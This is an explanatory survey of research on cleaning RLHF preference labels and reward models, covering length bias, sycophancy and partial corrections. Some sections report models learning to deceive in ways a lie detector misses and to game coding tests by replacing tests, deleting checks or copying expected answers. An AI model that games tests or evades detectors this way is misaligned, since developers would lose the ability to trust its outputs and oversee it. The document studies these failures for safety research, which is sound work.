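|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Delete the detected errors | 900 | 100 | 500 | 0.22 |
| Relabel the detected errors | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 0.41 |
| Relabel all errors | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

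Both partial treatments halve the number of wrong labels but create a preference for length. Relabelling creates a preference nearly twice as strong, for the same reason that one-sided correction did more damage than deletion in the two-class problem. Adjusting for random flips would strengthen the preference further. After relabelling, 10% of the labels are wrong, and correcting for e = 0.1 raises the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.51, because the formula is meant for balanced errors and the remaining errors are not balanced.

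A language model judge could have this blind spot if it favours long answers, which Lamparth and colleagues list as a known bias of such judges. It would flag labels that wrongly favour short answers but miss those that wrongly favour long ones. It would probably also flag some correct labels. If it relabelled 40 of the 400 pairs where annotators had rightly chosen the short answer, the log-odds would rise to 0.58.

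Real preference datasets are rarely neutral with respect to length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common ones and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Where errors already favour length, a detector that found only those errors would improve the data. Balancing the lengths also has a drawback, because length sometimes matters to the person asking. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

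### How training magnifies the tilt

Developers usually penalise a policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The strength of the penalty is called β. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO trains the model toward the same policy without a separate reward model.

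For a long and a short answer, Z cancels, and the odds of the long answer over the short one are the starting odds times exp((r_long − r_short)/β). Assume that the starting model gives both answers equally often and that the reward model has learned only the preference for length. After deletion, the difference in reward is about 0.223. At β = 0.05, the trained model therefore gives the long answer exp(4.46), or about 87, times as often as the short one.

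| β | Odds for the long answer after deletion | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 87 to 1 | 3,325 to 1 |

After deletion, the labels prefer the long answer in 56% of pairs, and the policy at β = 0.05 gives the long answer 99% of the time. Without cleaning, the odds of a long answer would have stayed at 1 to 1.

This is the worst case, because the formula describes ideal training run to its end, while real training usually stops earlier, and because the example's reward model scores answers only by length. If it could also measure quality, a better short answer would still outscore a worse long one, since 80% of the labels in that half of the data are right. The length bonus would then mainly affect the ranking of answers of similar quality.

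In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the same mechanism for a different bias, one towards agreeing with a user's false belief. They proved that when the drift penalty is strong and the Bradley-Terry model fits the data, the policy agrees more often if and only if the average log-odds in the labels favour agreement over correction.

The average log-odds can favour one kind of answer even when most votes favour the other. Suppose annotators compare ten pairs of answers. In nine of them, 60% prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so training would make the policy agree slightly less. If a cleaning rule deleted the tenth pair as an outlier, training would make the policy agree more.

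The researchers also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These experiments confirm that the difference in average reward predicts whether agreement becomes more or less common, but they didn't involve cleaned data.

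### Errors that depend on the answers

Removing detected errors can skew the remaining data only if the detector misses some types of error more than others, which is more likely if the errors follow patterns. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they do, because annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 1.4% of the labels are wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. An error rate of 48% would make the labels barely better than chance, so in many of the pairs flagged in SHP, probably neither response is clearly better.

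Some inconsistency comes from the annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores in more than half of these comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's condition while working also shifts the labels systematically.

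Asking annotators to check their own work may not reveal these errors. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show both answers side by side, though, so a careful reviewer who could see both might do better.

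Errors are most to be expected on close calls, and the evidence on how much they matter looks contradictory. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest difference in reward model scores, the reward signal nearly disappeared. Swapping the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. But Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where errors on close calls did little harm. They trained a simulated cart to balance a pole, using labels from a small vision-language model that were wrong 46% of the time, mostly for similar-looking images. Training worked reasonably well with these labels but failed with random errors at the same rate.

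One possible explanation is how many of the close pairs were mislabelled. If half the labels on close pairs are wrong, a model learns nothing from them about which response is better. Wu made all of these labels wrong, which trains the model to prefer the worse response.

Li and colleagues also tested RIME, a method that drops or flips labels that contradict its reward model's predictions. Its designers had tested it on random errors. On three simulated walking and running robots with eight types of error, RIME did not come first in 56% to 94% of the settings, depending on the robot, although none of the competing methods included a step for finding wrong labels. Patterned errors weren't always harder for RIME than random ones. It often performed better when the errors depended on the force in the robot's joints, perhaps because such errors were easy to recognise.

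Gao and colleagues similarly found that the effect of filtering depended on the type of error. They deleted pairs whose two answers were too close in quality. This didn't help with random errors, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. It consistently helped when errors were concentrated in pairs of similar quality, even though it removed over half the data, but the strictest filtering hurt. Their filter used the same scoring model that defined which labels were right, so it couldn't misjudge how close two answers were, and a developer's filter would be less reliable.

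### Deleting or flipping suspect labels

Early results favoured flipping labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and sorted the pairs by the models' average support for the label. Reward models trained only on the least supported fifth did worse than guessing. Models trained on the same pairs with the labels flipped did better.

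That alone doesn't prove the labels were wrong. As with the Google Play apps, examples selected for contradicting a pattern will teach its reverse. But when Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label held-out pairs, it agreed with only 16% of the 500 least supported labels, against 96% of the 500 most supported. For pairs where the ten models saw almost no difference, agreement was 54%, so flipping those labels would be close to guessing. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries, and the resulting models beat their starting models more often than models trained on the original labels did.

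Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They used DPO to train Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each version of the data, then scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for the methods that use a judge or reward models to look for wrong labels.

| Labels marked as wrong | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
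|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o prefers the rejected answer | Delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same data give the label least support | Delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| More than half of six public reward models disagree | Delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
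| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six disagree | Delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Deleting the pairs marked by a majority of the six reward models gave the best score on all four datasets. Most other methods were unreliable. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of 52 cases. For the five methods that came in both a deleting and a flipping version, flipping lowered the score in 17 of 20 cases and deleting in 7 of 20.

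Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose a share q of the marked labels are wrong. Flipping the marked labels corrects that share and makes the rest wrong, so it reduces errors only if q is above one half. Deleting them lowers the dataset's error rate whenever q is above that rate, which is much easier to achieve. This may also explain why the benchmark's results differ from those of the earlier studies, because flipping after a vote helped on HH-RLHF, which seems to have many wrong labels.

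Flipping the label also can't repair a pair that has a different problem. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. In other datasets, both answers were sometimes harmful.

The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are the strangest. Compared with deleting nothing, deleting only the clearest errors, the pairs that all six reward models marked, almost halved the score. Deleting every pair that a majority marked, a larger set that includes the first, raised the score by a third. The cause is unclear, but three of the four treatments based on votes scored about 3.2, which suggests a common change in how the model answered. When GPT-4o compared answers directly, there was no such collapse, and it rated the model trained after the unanimous deletions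 at least as good as the uncleaned one on 52.5% of prompts.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. On HH-RLHF, deleting the least supported 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend, and the table shows the best of the four. With another training algorithm, CPO, the majority vote lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li couldn't measure what share of the wrong labels each detector caught or check whether it missed one kind of error more than another.

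More recent methods judge a pair by its effect on the trained model. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) adjust a weight on each pair to minimise the reward model's loss on a small, trusted dataset. They used 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 6,796 trusted pairs about science, mathematics and programming. The loss on separate test pairs was 0.578 with their method, 0.619 with the best method that scored pairs and deleted the low-scoring ones, and about 0.68 without weighting.

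Because the weights change together, this approach can in principle keep an error that offsets another. But it depends entirely on the trusted pairs, so if those favour long answers, the weights will too. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead adds pairs labelled as equally good, choosing those that most reduce the model's reliance on an irrelevant feature.

### Labels informed by a lie detector

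Cleaning preference labels can also change which flaws the policy learns to produce. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on the model's internal activations for 5% of the dataset, then simulated annotators who consulted the detector when labelling the rest. These annotators preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and usually rejected a detected one.

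With these annotators, the labels favour the truth on average once the detector finds more than about 40% of the lies. That was enough for one training method but not for another:

| Training method | Detection rate | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% once the detection rate was below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so it mostly picks up whether the labels favour lies in general. Under GRPO, the model generates its own answers, so it can find the particular lies that score well. How much the labels favour lies on average is then a poor guide to how deceptive the model becomes, because the model can concentrate on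 lies the detector misses.

The strength of the drift penalty, β, also mattered. At a detection rate of about 70%, GRPO produced roughly 90% undetected deception when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. At about 90% detection, β made much less difference. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't help against wrong labels in DPO, so whether it helps seems to depend on the training method and the type of error.

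Allowing the detector to flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised its detection rate from about 68% to 91%, which was enough to move GRPO's results from mostly deceptive to mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong drift penalty, a method such as DPO that limits exploration, and a second detector that isn't used for labelling.

The second detector matters because the policies that learned to deceive almost always evaded the first. Without any detector, these annotators would have preferred most lies, so a deceptive policy would have been likely anyway. But using the weak detector meant that the developer could no longer rely on it to find the remaining lies. In one deceptive policy, however, many answers still scored well above truthful ones on the original detector, though below its threshold. A lower threshold could have caught them, but with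 more false alarms.

The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other settings, because the experiments used one dataset, simulated annotators and models of at most 8 billion parameters that already had some training in honesty. Larger models may be easier to monitor, since detectors based on activations become more accurate as models grow. But larger models may also learn a detector's blind spot from fewer missed lies. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of β.

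## Removing one bias from a reward model

A developer can correct the reward model instead of cleaning the preference labels, for instance by adding a length penalty. This is also partial cleaning, because reward models have many biases and a length penalty corrects only one. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy may then exploit another bias more than before, which they call reward bias substitution.

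### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

They tested the idea on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, every extra 100 tokens reduced the score by 8 points. The table shows averages over four training runs with different random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

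| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence, open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
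| Right answers changed to wrong ones after the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The model also had to state how likely its answers were to be right on the open questions, which came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The strongest penalty shortened the answers, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. But on open questions the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the drop in accuracy. Training without the penalty did not cause these problems. Sycophancy, in the last row, showed no clear trend.

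Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a link between length and confidence. Language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A length penalty discourages hedging, and the policy loses no reward by dropping it. The researchers didn't check whether this reward model favoured confidence in the answers the policy wrote.

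The experiment is less clear as a test of removing a bias, because there was little length bias to remove. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. Answers couldn't exceed 256 tokens during training, and the reward model's developers had already curated its data to avoid a preference for long answers, as *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. Only λ = 8, which made answers shorter than the original model's, caused clear harm. Even then, the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 29% to 52%, so the four runs probably differed a lot.

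### Why removing one bias changes another

A simplified model from the same paper shows how a length correction can affect confidence. Give every answer three features: length, confidence and quality. Measure each in standard deviations from the starting model's average. The reward model adds up all three, although the developer cares only about quality. If the features follow a normal distribution, the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty moves the average of feature i by

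shift in i = (1/β) × the sum over all features j of (correlation of i and j) × (reward per unit of j)

A feature changes because of its own reward and the rewards for features that tend to accompany it in the starting model's answers.

Suppose β and the reward per unit of each feature are both 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and slightly better (+0.25), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. A length penalty of 1 then removes the length bias exactly, and a penalty of 2 turns it into an equally strong bias against length.

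| Length penalty | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | −1.25 | +1.5 | +0.75 |

Without a penalty, the reward for confidence raises confidence by 1, and the reward for length lowers it by 0.5 because long answers hedge more. The two biases partly offset each other, as the two kinds of label error did in the two-class problem, so removing the length reward raises confidence. A penalty of 2 raises it above the level the confidence reward alone would produce. Quality falls because longer answers were slightly better.

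In this model the reward for confidence never changes, so "redirected pressure" is a loose description. It can be more accurate in practice, because some training methods divide rewards by their spread. If removing the length reward narrows that spread, each remaining bias has more influence.

The formula also shows when it is safe to correct one bias alone. Removing a length reward of size a changes confidence by −(correlation) × a/β. Confidence doesn't change if it is uncorrelated with length in the starting model's answers, and it changes little if the length bias is weak or the drift penalty β is strong. If longer answers tend to be more confident, removing the length reward reduces both biases. Answer quality doesn't change if it is unrelated to length, and it improves if longer answers tend to be worse. Real reward models aren't simple sums, so these conditions are only a guide.

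Real features are often correlated, but the direction can vary. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although it didn't clearly do so in the training experiment. The models also gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on the behaviour, which had no reliable link to the length of their answers. Another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that length and sycophancy rose together. A policy that learned to exploit either bias also did more of the other.

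### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained with the corrected reward model to one trained with the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether any bias besides the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
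| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The runs with λ = 8 fall under harmful substitution. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for plain success, because the improvement in quality hides the change in another bias. The classification counts any change in another bias as substitution, even a decrease, so substitution doesn't always mean that a second bias got worse.

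Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve quality. Or the feature may carry useful information, in which case even a weak correction lowers quality.

Balancing preference data by length can lower accuracy when length carries useful information. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), the study mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 62% to 59% after balancing. The reward model's failure rate rose from 19% to 44% on pairs where annotators favoured the longer answer, and fell from 64% to 37% on the others.

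The effect on the policy was larger. Reinforcement learning with the original reward model lengthened answers from 198 to 261 tokens, while using the reward model trained on balanced data shortened them to 125. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the answers from the balanced version in 25% of comparisons and those from the original in 45%. Bu and colleagues didn't measure other biases, so the lower preference for the balanced version could be due to either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

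Their own method separates the reward for length from the reward for quality, then adds some of the length reward back depending on the prompt. A request to explain something simply may call for more detail than a factual question. The resulting reward model was 63% accurate. GPT-4o judged the answers from the policy trained with it better than the original policy's 37% of the time and worse 28% of the time, although they were shorter, averaging 228 tokens. Bu and colleagues note that policies don't learn to exploit length with every model and dataset, so the correction isn't always needed.

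### What a fixed test set can't show

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a test set can always distinguish among success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

The paper's proof uses the simplified model and changes only the starting policy, keeping the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same. The table follows the proof but reverses the sign of one correlation, so confidence rises in the table where the second bias falls in the proof. In every row, the developer removes the length reward exactly.

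| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score based on the test answers is the same in all four rows, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. The outcomes differ because length accompanies different features in the answers each policy writes, and the test set doesn't contain those answers. Adding more test answers of the same kind, or measuring more of their features, therefore doesn't help.

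Fixed tests can still be informative, even though the proof shows that they can't guarantee success. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, other researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies did after reinforcement learning. A developer who draws the test answers from the starting policy can also try to predict the outcome by giving more weight to high-reward answers. This works poorly if the trained policy writes answers that the starting policy almost never would.

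Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring quality and all the relevant biases in the trained policies' own answers. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, it is difficult to choose what to measure. In their experiment, a developer who tested the policy only on multiple-choice questions would have seen no harm.

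### A correction that worked only on average

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate from each score. The correction needs no retraining and can process over 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Policies trained on the corrected rewards won more length-adjusted comparisons in all four combinations of language model and reward model tested.

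Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to five reward models. Across all answers to general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so the bias seemed almost gone. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Among answers to a single prompt, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and on mathematics problems it rose from 0.08 to 0.10.

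The two measures can differ because some questions call for longer answers than others. A correlation across all questions mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. A policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same question, so only differences between those answers affect what it learns.

After the correction, two reward models chose slightly worse answers than before, two chose slightly better ones, and one chose answers that were about as good. The win rates against the uncorrected models' choices were all within two percentage points of 50%. On mathematics, one reward model's accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%, and the others' accuracy changed little. The researchers didn't tune the correction for each reward model, so it might work better with other settings.

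### What published corrections leave unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning, and none had enough evidence to establish clear success. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. Twelve others improved the trained policy's results, but their papers reported too little about biases other than the target. For the remaining 13, the papers didn't isolate or measure the effect on true quality. No study measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length correction seems likely to affect it.

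*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, one of the twelve, trained a reward model with extra pairs of answers, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%. This may well be a plain success, but the published results don't rule out that the policy also became more confident or more sycophantic.

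Lamparth and colleagues give developers several pieces of advice:

- Use the corrected reward model to train a policy briefly, or to choose the best of several answers, and examine the results.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and judge quality by something independent of the reward model.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report how widely the reward scores spread before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.
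- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong.

These tests cost more than scoring a fixed set of answers, and they cover only the biases that the developer thought to measure.

### Biases that can be removed with little damage

Fein and colleagues had more success with corrections inside the reward model. To find the direction that represents length in its activations, they subtracted the average activations for concise correct answers from those for wordy correct answers. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new answer, the correction is

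h_new = h − (p · h)p

The reward model then computes its score from h_new. Fein and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models. In an older one, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, penalising wordy answers so much that they often scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The researchers think that earlier efforts to remove length bias caused this. The correction reduced the bias in both directions.

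The correction also reduced two other biases. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the correction reduced this penalty in all five models. It also significantly weakened a preference for answers in certain positions in a list in three models.

These corrections only slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, from 70.1% before any correction to 69.3% after all three together. Correcting uncertainty alone left it at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues had decided to accept a loss of up to five points, which is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on that benchmark.

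However, the right strength of removal varied between reward models. In a related test, the researchers removed the directions that represent stated confidence and checked whether the models then preferred high confidence for correct answers and low confidence for wrong ones. Full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Half-strength removal left the second model's correlation at 0.35. The directions apparently contained both a bias towards confident answers and useful information about which answers were right.

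Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy by selecting questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer, then adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the corresponding direction couldn't reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. The researchers thought a preference for the writing styles of particular language models was also too complex for this method. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, address more complex biases by training the reward model so that its internal representation carries as little information as possible about the unwanted feature. They report that this reduced length, sycophancy and format biases while improving the trained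 policies.

A ranking benchmark is a fixed test that can miss substitution. Fein and colleagues also used the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers. The chosen answers beat the uncorrected model's choices for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but lost for the fifth, with 46.2%. The correction beat *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on average, but the comparison wasn't independent, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers. Fein and colleagues didn't measure whether the chosen answers had become more confident or more sycophantic, so "removed cleanly" means that quality mostly held.

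### Evidence from other experiments

Only Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment measured both a drop in quality and a change in another bias, and it used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. When other researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a length penalty, quality still declined late in training, and the policies refused too many requests. The researchers showed the refusals only through examples and didn't compare their frequency with that of a policy trained without the penalty.

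In a study of DPO, a length penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45% when β was 0.05. Changes at other values of β were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers measured no other bias, so the drop could simply be the result of overcorrecting for length.

Image classification offers a closer parallel. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, features that usually accompany a class without defining it, such as grass in photographs of cows. If most of the cows also stand near a fence, a classifier that can no longer rely on the grass may rely more on the fence. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that correcting for one labelled shortcut increased a classifier's reliance on another, unlabelled one. The corrected classifier's accuracy fell more than an ordinary classifier's when only the second shortcut was missing, but less when both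 were missing.

The obvious response is to correct several shortcuts together. One of the methods in Lamparth and colleagues' survey brought several correlations close to zero on test data. But a policy that learns from its own answers can find biases that were rare in the data used for the correction, so the test results don't show how a policy will behave after training.

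## Penalising or dropping only the reward hacks that are detected

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so removing the reward for one kind of hack can make another kind more common.

### How a missed hack gains ground

Suppose each of a policy's attempts scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and two kinds of hack, A and B, always pass. The detector catches every A and no B. Both hacks are rare at first, but A is more common than B. GRPO reinforces an attempt according to how far its score is above the average, so the table shows how far B's score is above the average while B is still rare.

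| Situation | Average score | Lead of hack B |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning, and A has grown to 90% of attempts | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Cleaning has eliminated A | 0.60 | 0.40 |

B scores 1 in both rows, but its lead is ten times larger after cleaning because the other attempts score less. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the scores, which reduces the factor from ten to four. Without cleaning, A spreads first because it had a head start, and once it dominates, the policy gains almost nothing by switching to B.

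Penalising and dropping have different effects on a hack that the detector catches only some of the time. Let d be the detection rate for that kind of hack, P the penalty and m the average score of the attempts in the comparison. The average push towards the hack is

- with a penalty: 1 − dP − m
- with dropping: (1 − d)(1 − m)

A large enough penalty makes the first expression negative, even if d is small. The second stays positive as long as d and m are both below 1, so dropping 90% of these hacks slows their growth but doesn't reverse it. For a hack that the detector never catches, d is 0 and both expressions equal 1 − m, regardless of the penalty.

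### An arithmetic task with three kinds of hack

Ward and colleagues observed this kind of switch when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a few numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with the target 98, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and earns full reward if its solution passes its own version of the test. This allows three kinds of hack:

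- replacing the test with one that always passes
- deleting the check that the solution uses each number only once
- changing the problem to an easier one and solving that.

Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked on 4.7% of its attempts. It replaced the test on 2.0%, deleted the check on 1.6% and changed the problem on 0.8%. The detector caught every replaced test but neither of the other two kinds, so it detected about 43% of the hacks.

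Without intervention, the policy learned to replace the test on most attempts. Two of the three training runs collapsed, and the average rate of honest solutions fell far below the starting model's. With a penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test but deleted the check on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as expected, because deleting the check was never penalised. The detection rate fell from 43% to zero, although the detector was the same.

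This is the third of the three outcomes, in which the model hacks less than it would without cleaning, but the developer can't see any of the hacking. The hacking rate was still more than five times what it was before reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues also simulated a developer who subtracts twice each model's rate of detected hacks from its test-passing score and picks the model with the highest result. Among the methods other than their own, this developer would have chosen a penalised model that hacked on 28% of its attempts.

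The paper's method, gradient routing, left the reward for detected hacks in place but confined what the model learned from them to parameters that the researchers later removed. The undetected kinds of hack didn't spread during this training, which supports the explanation that they spread under a penalty because the detected kind no longer earned reward.

The researchers then tried the trained models on a version of LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, where the models could again edit the tests. They hadn't trained the models to hack these problems.

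| Hack on LeetCode problems | Before reinforcement learning | After training without intervention | After training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that always passes | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Expected answers copied into the solution | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Test replaced in another way | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.6% |

The penalty's effect carried over to the new problems, but mainly for the kind of hack it had targeted. Copying the expected answers was impossible in the arithmetic task, so training there never rewarded or penalised it. Copying was about as common on the new problems after training with the penalty as without it. The penalty figures are averages over three runs that differed a lot, with a standard error of about 10 points for copied answers.

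### The banana and five other small tasks

Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions about objects, such as the colour of a banana. A right answer earns 1.0, and on colour questions each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1. The detector detects all of these words except "indeed". The penalty for detection here was 10.

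| Answer | Reward | Does the detector mark it? | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" without an intervention, but consistently used "indeed" with the penalty. Dropping the marked answers also leaves answers that use "indeed" with the highest reward.

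Random misses by the detector would be much easier to compensate for. With a penalty of only 2, the average reward for "actually" would be 1.1 − 2d, where d is the fraction of its uses that the detector catches. That average is below 1.0 whenever d is above 5%. No penalty lowers the average reward for "indeed" below 1.0.

In another task, the model had to repeat a phrase exactly once but earned extra reward for repeating it again, and the detector missed the repetitions if other words came between them. In a third, the model had to sort a list but also earned reward for copying it unsorted, and the detector missed this if commas separated the numbers. Across the six tasks, penalising detected hacks and dropping them both nearly eliminated those hacks but left high rates of undetected ones. Some of the undetected hacks had been very rare at first. In the phrase task, about 0.2% of the initial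 answers contained one.

The researchers adjusted the toy tasks until penalties failed in this way, and chose the arithmetic task and its detector because penalties failed there too. The experiments therefore show that penalties can push a policy into a detector's blind spot, but not how often this happens. The detectors were simple rules, and a language model judge might have blind spots that are less clearly defined.

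### Whether the policy finds the missed hack

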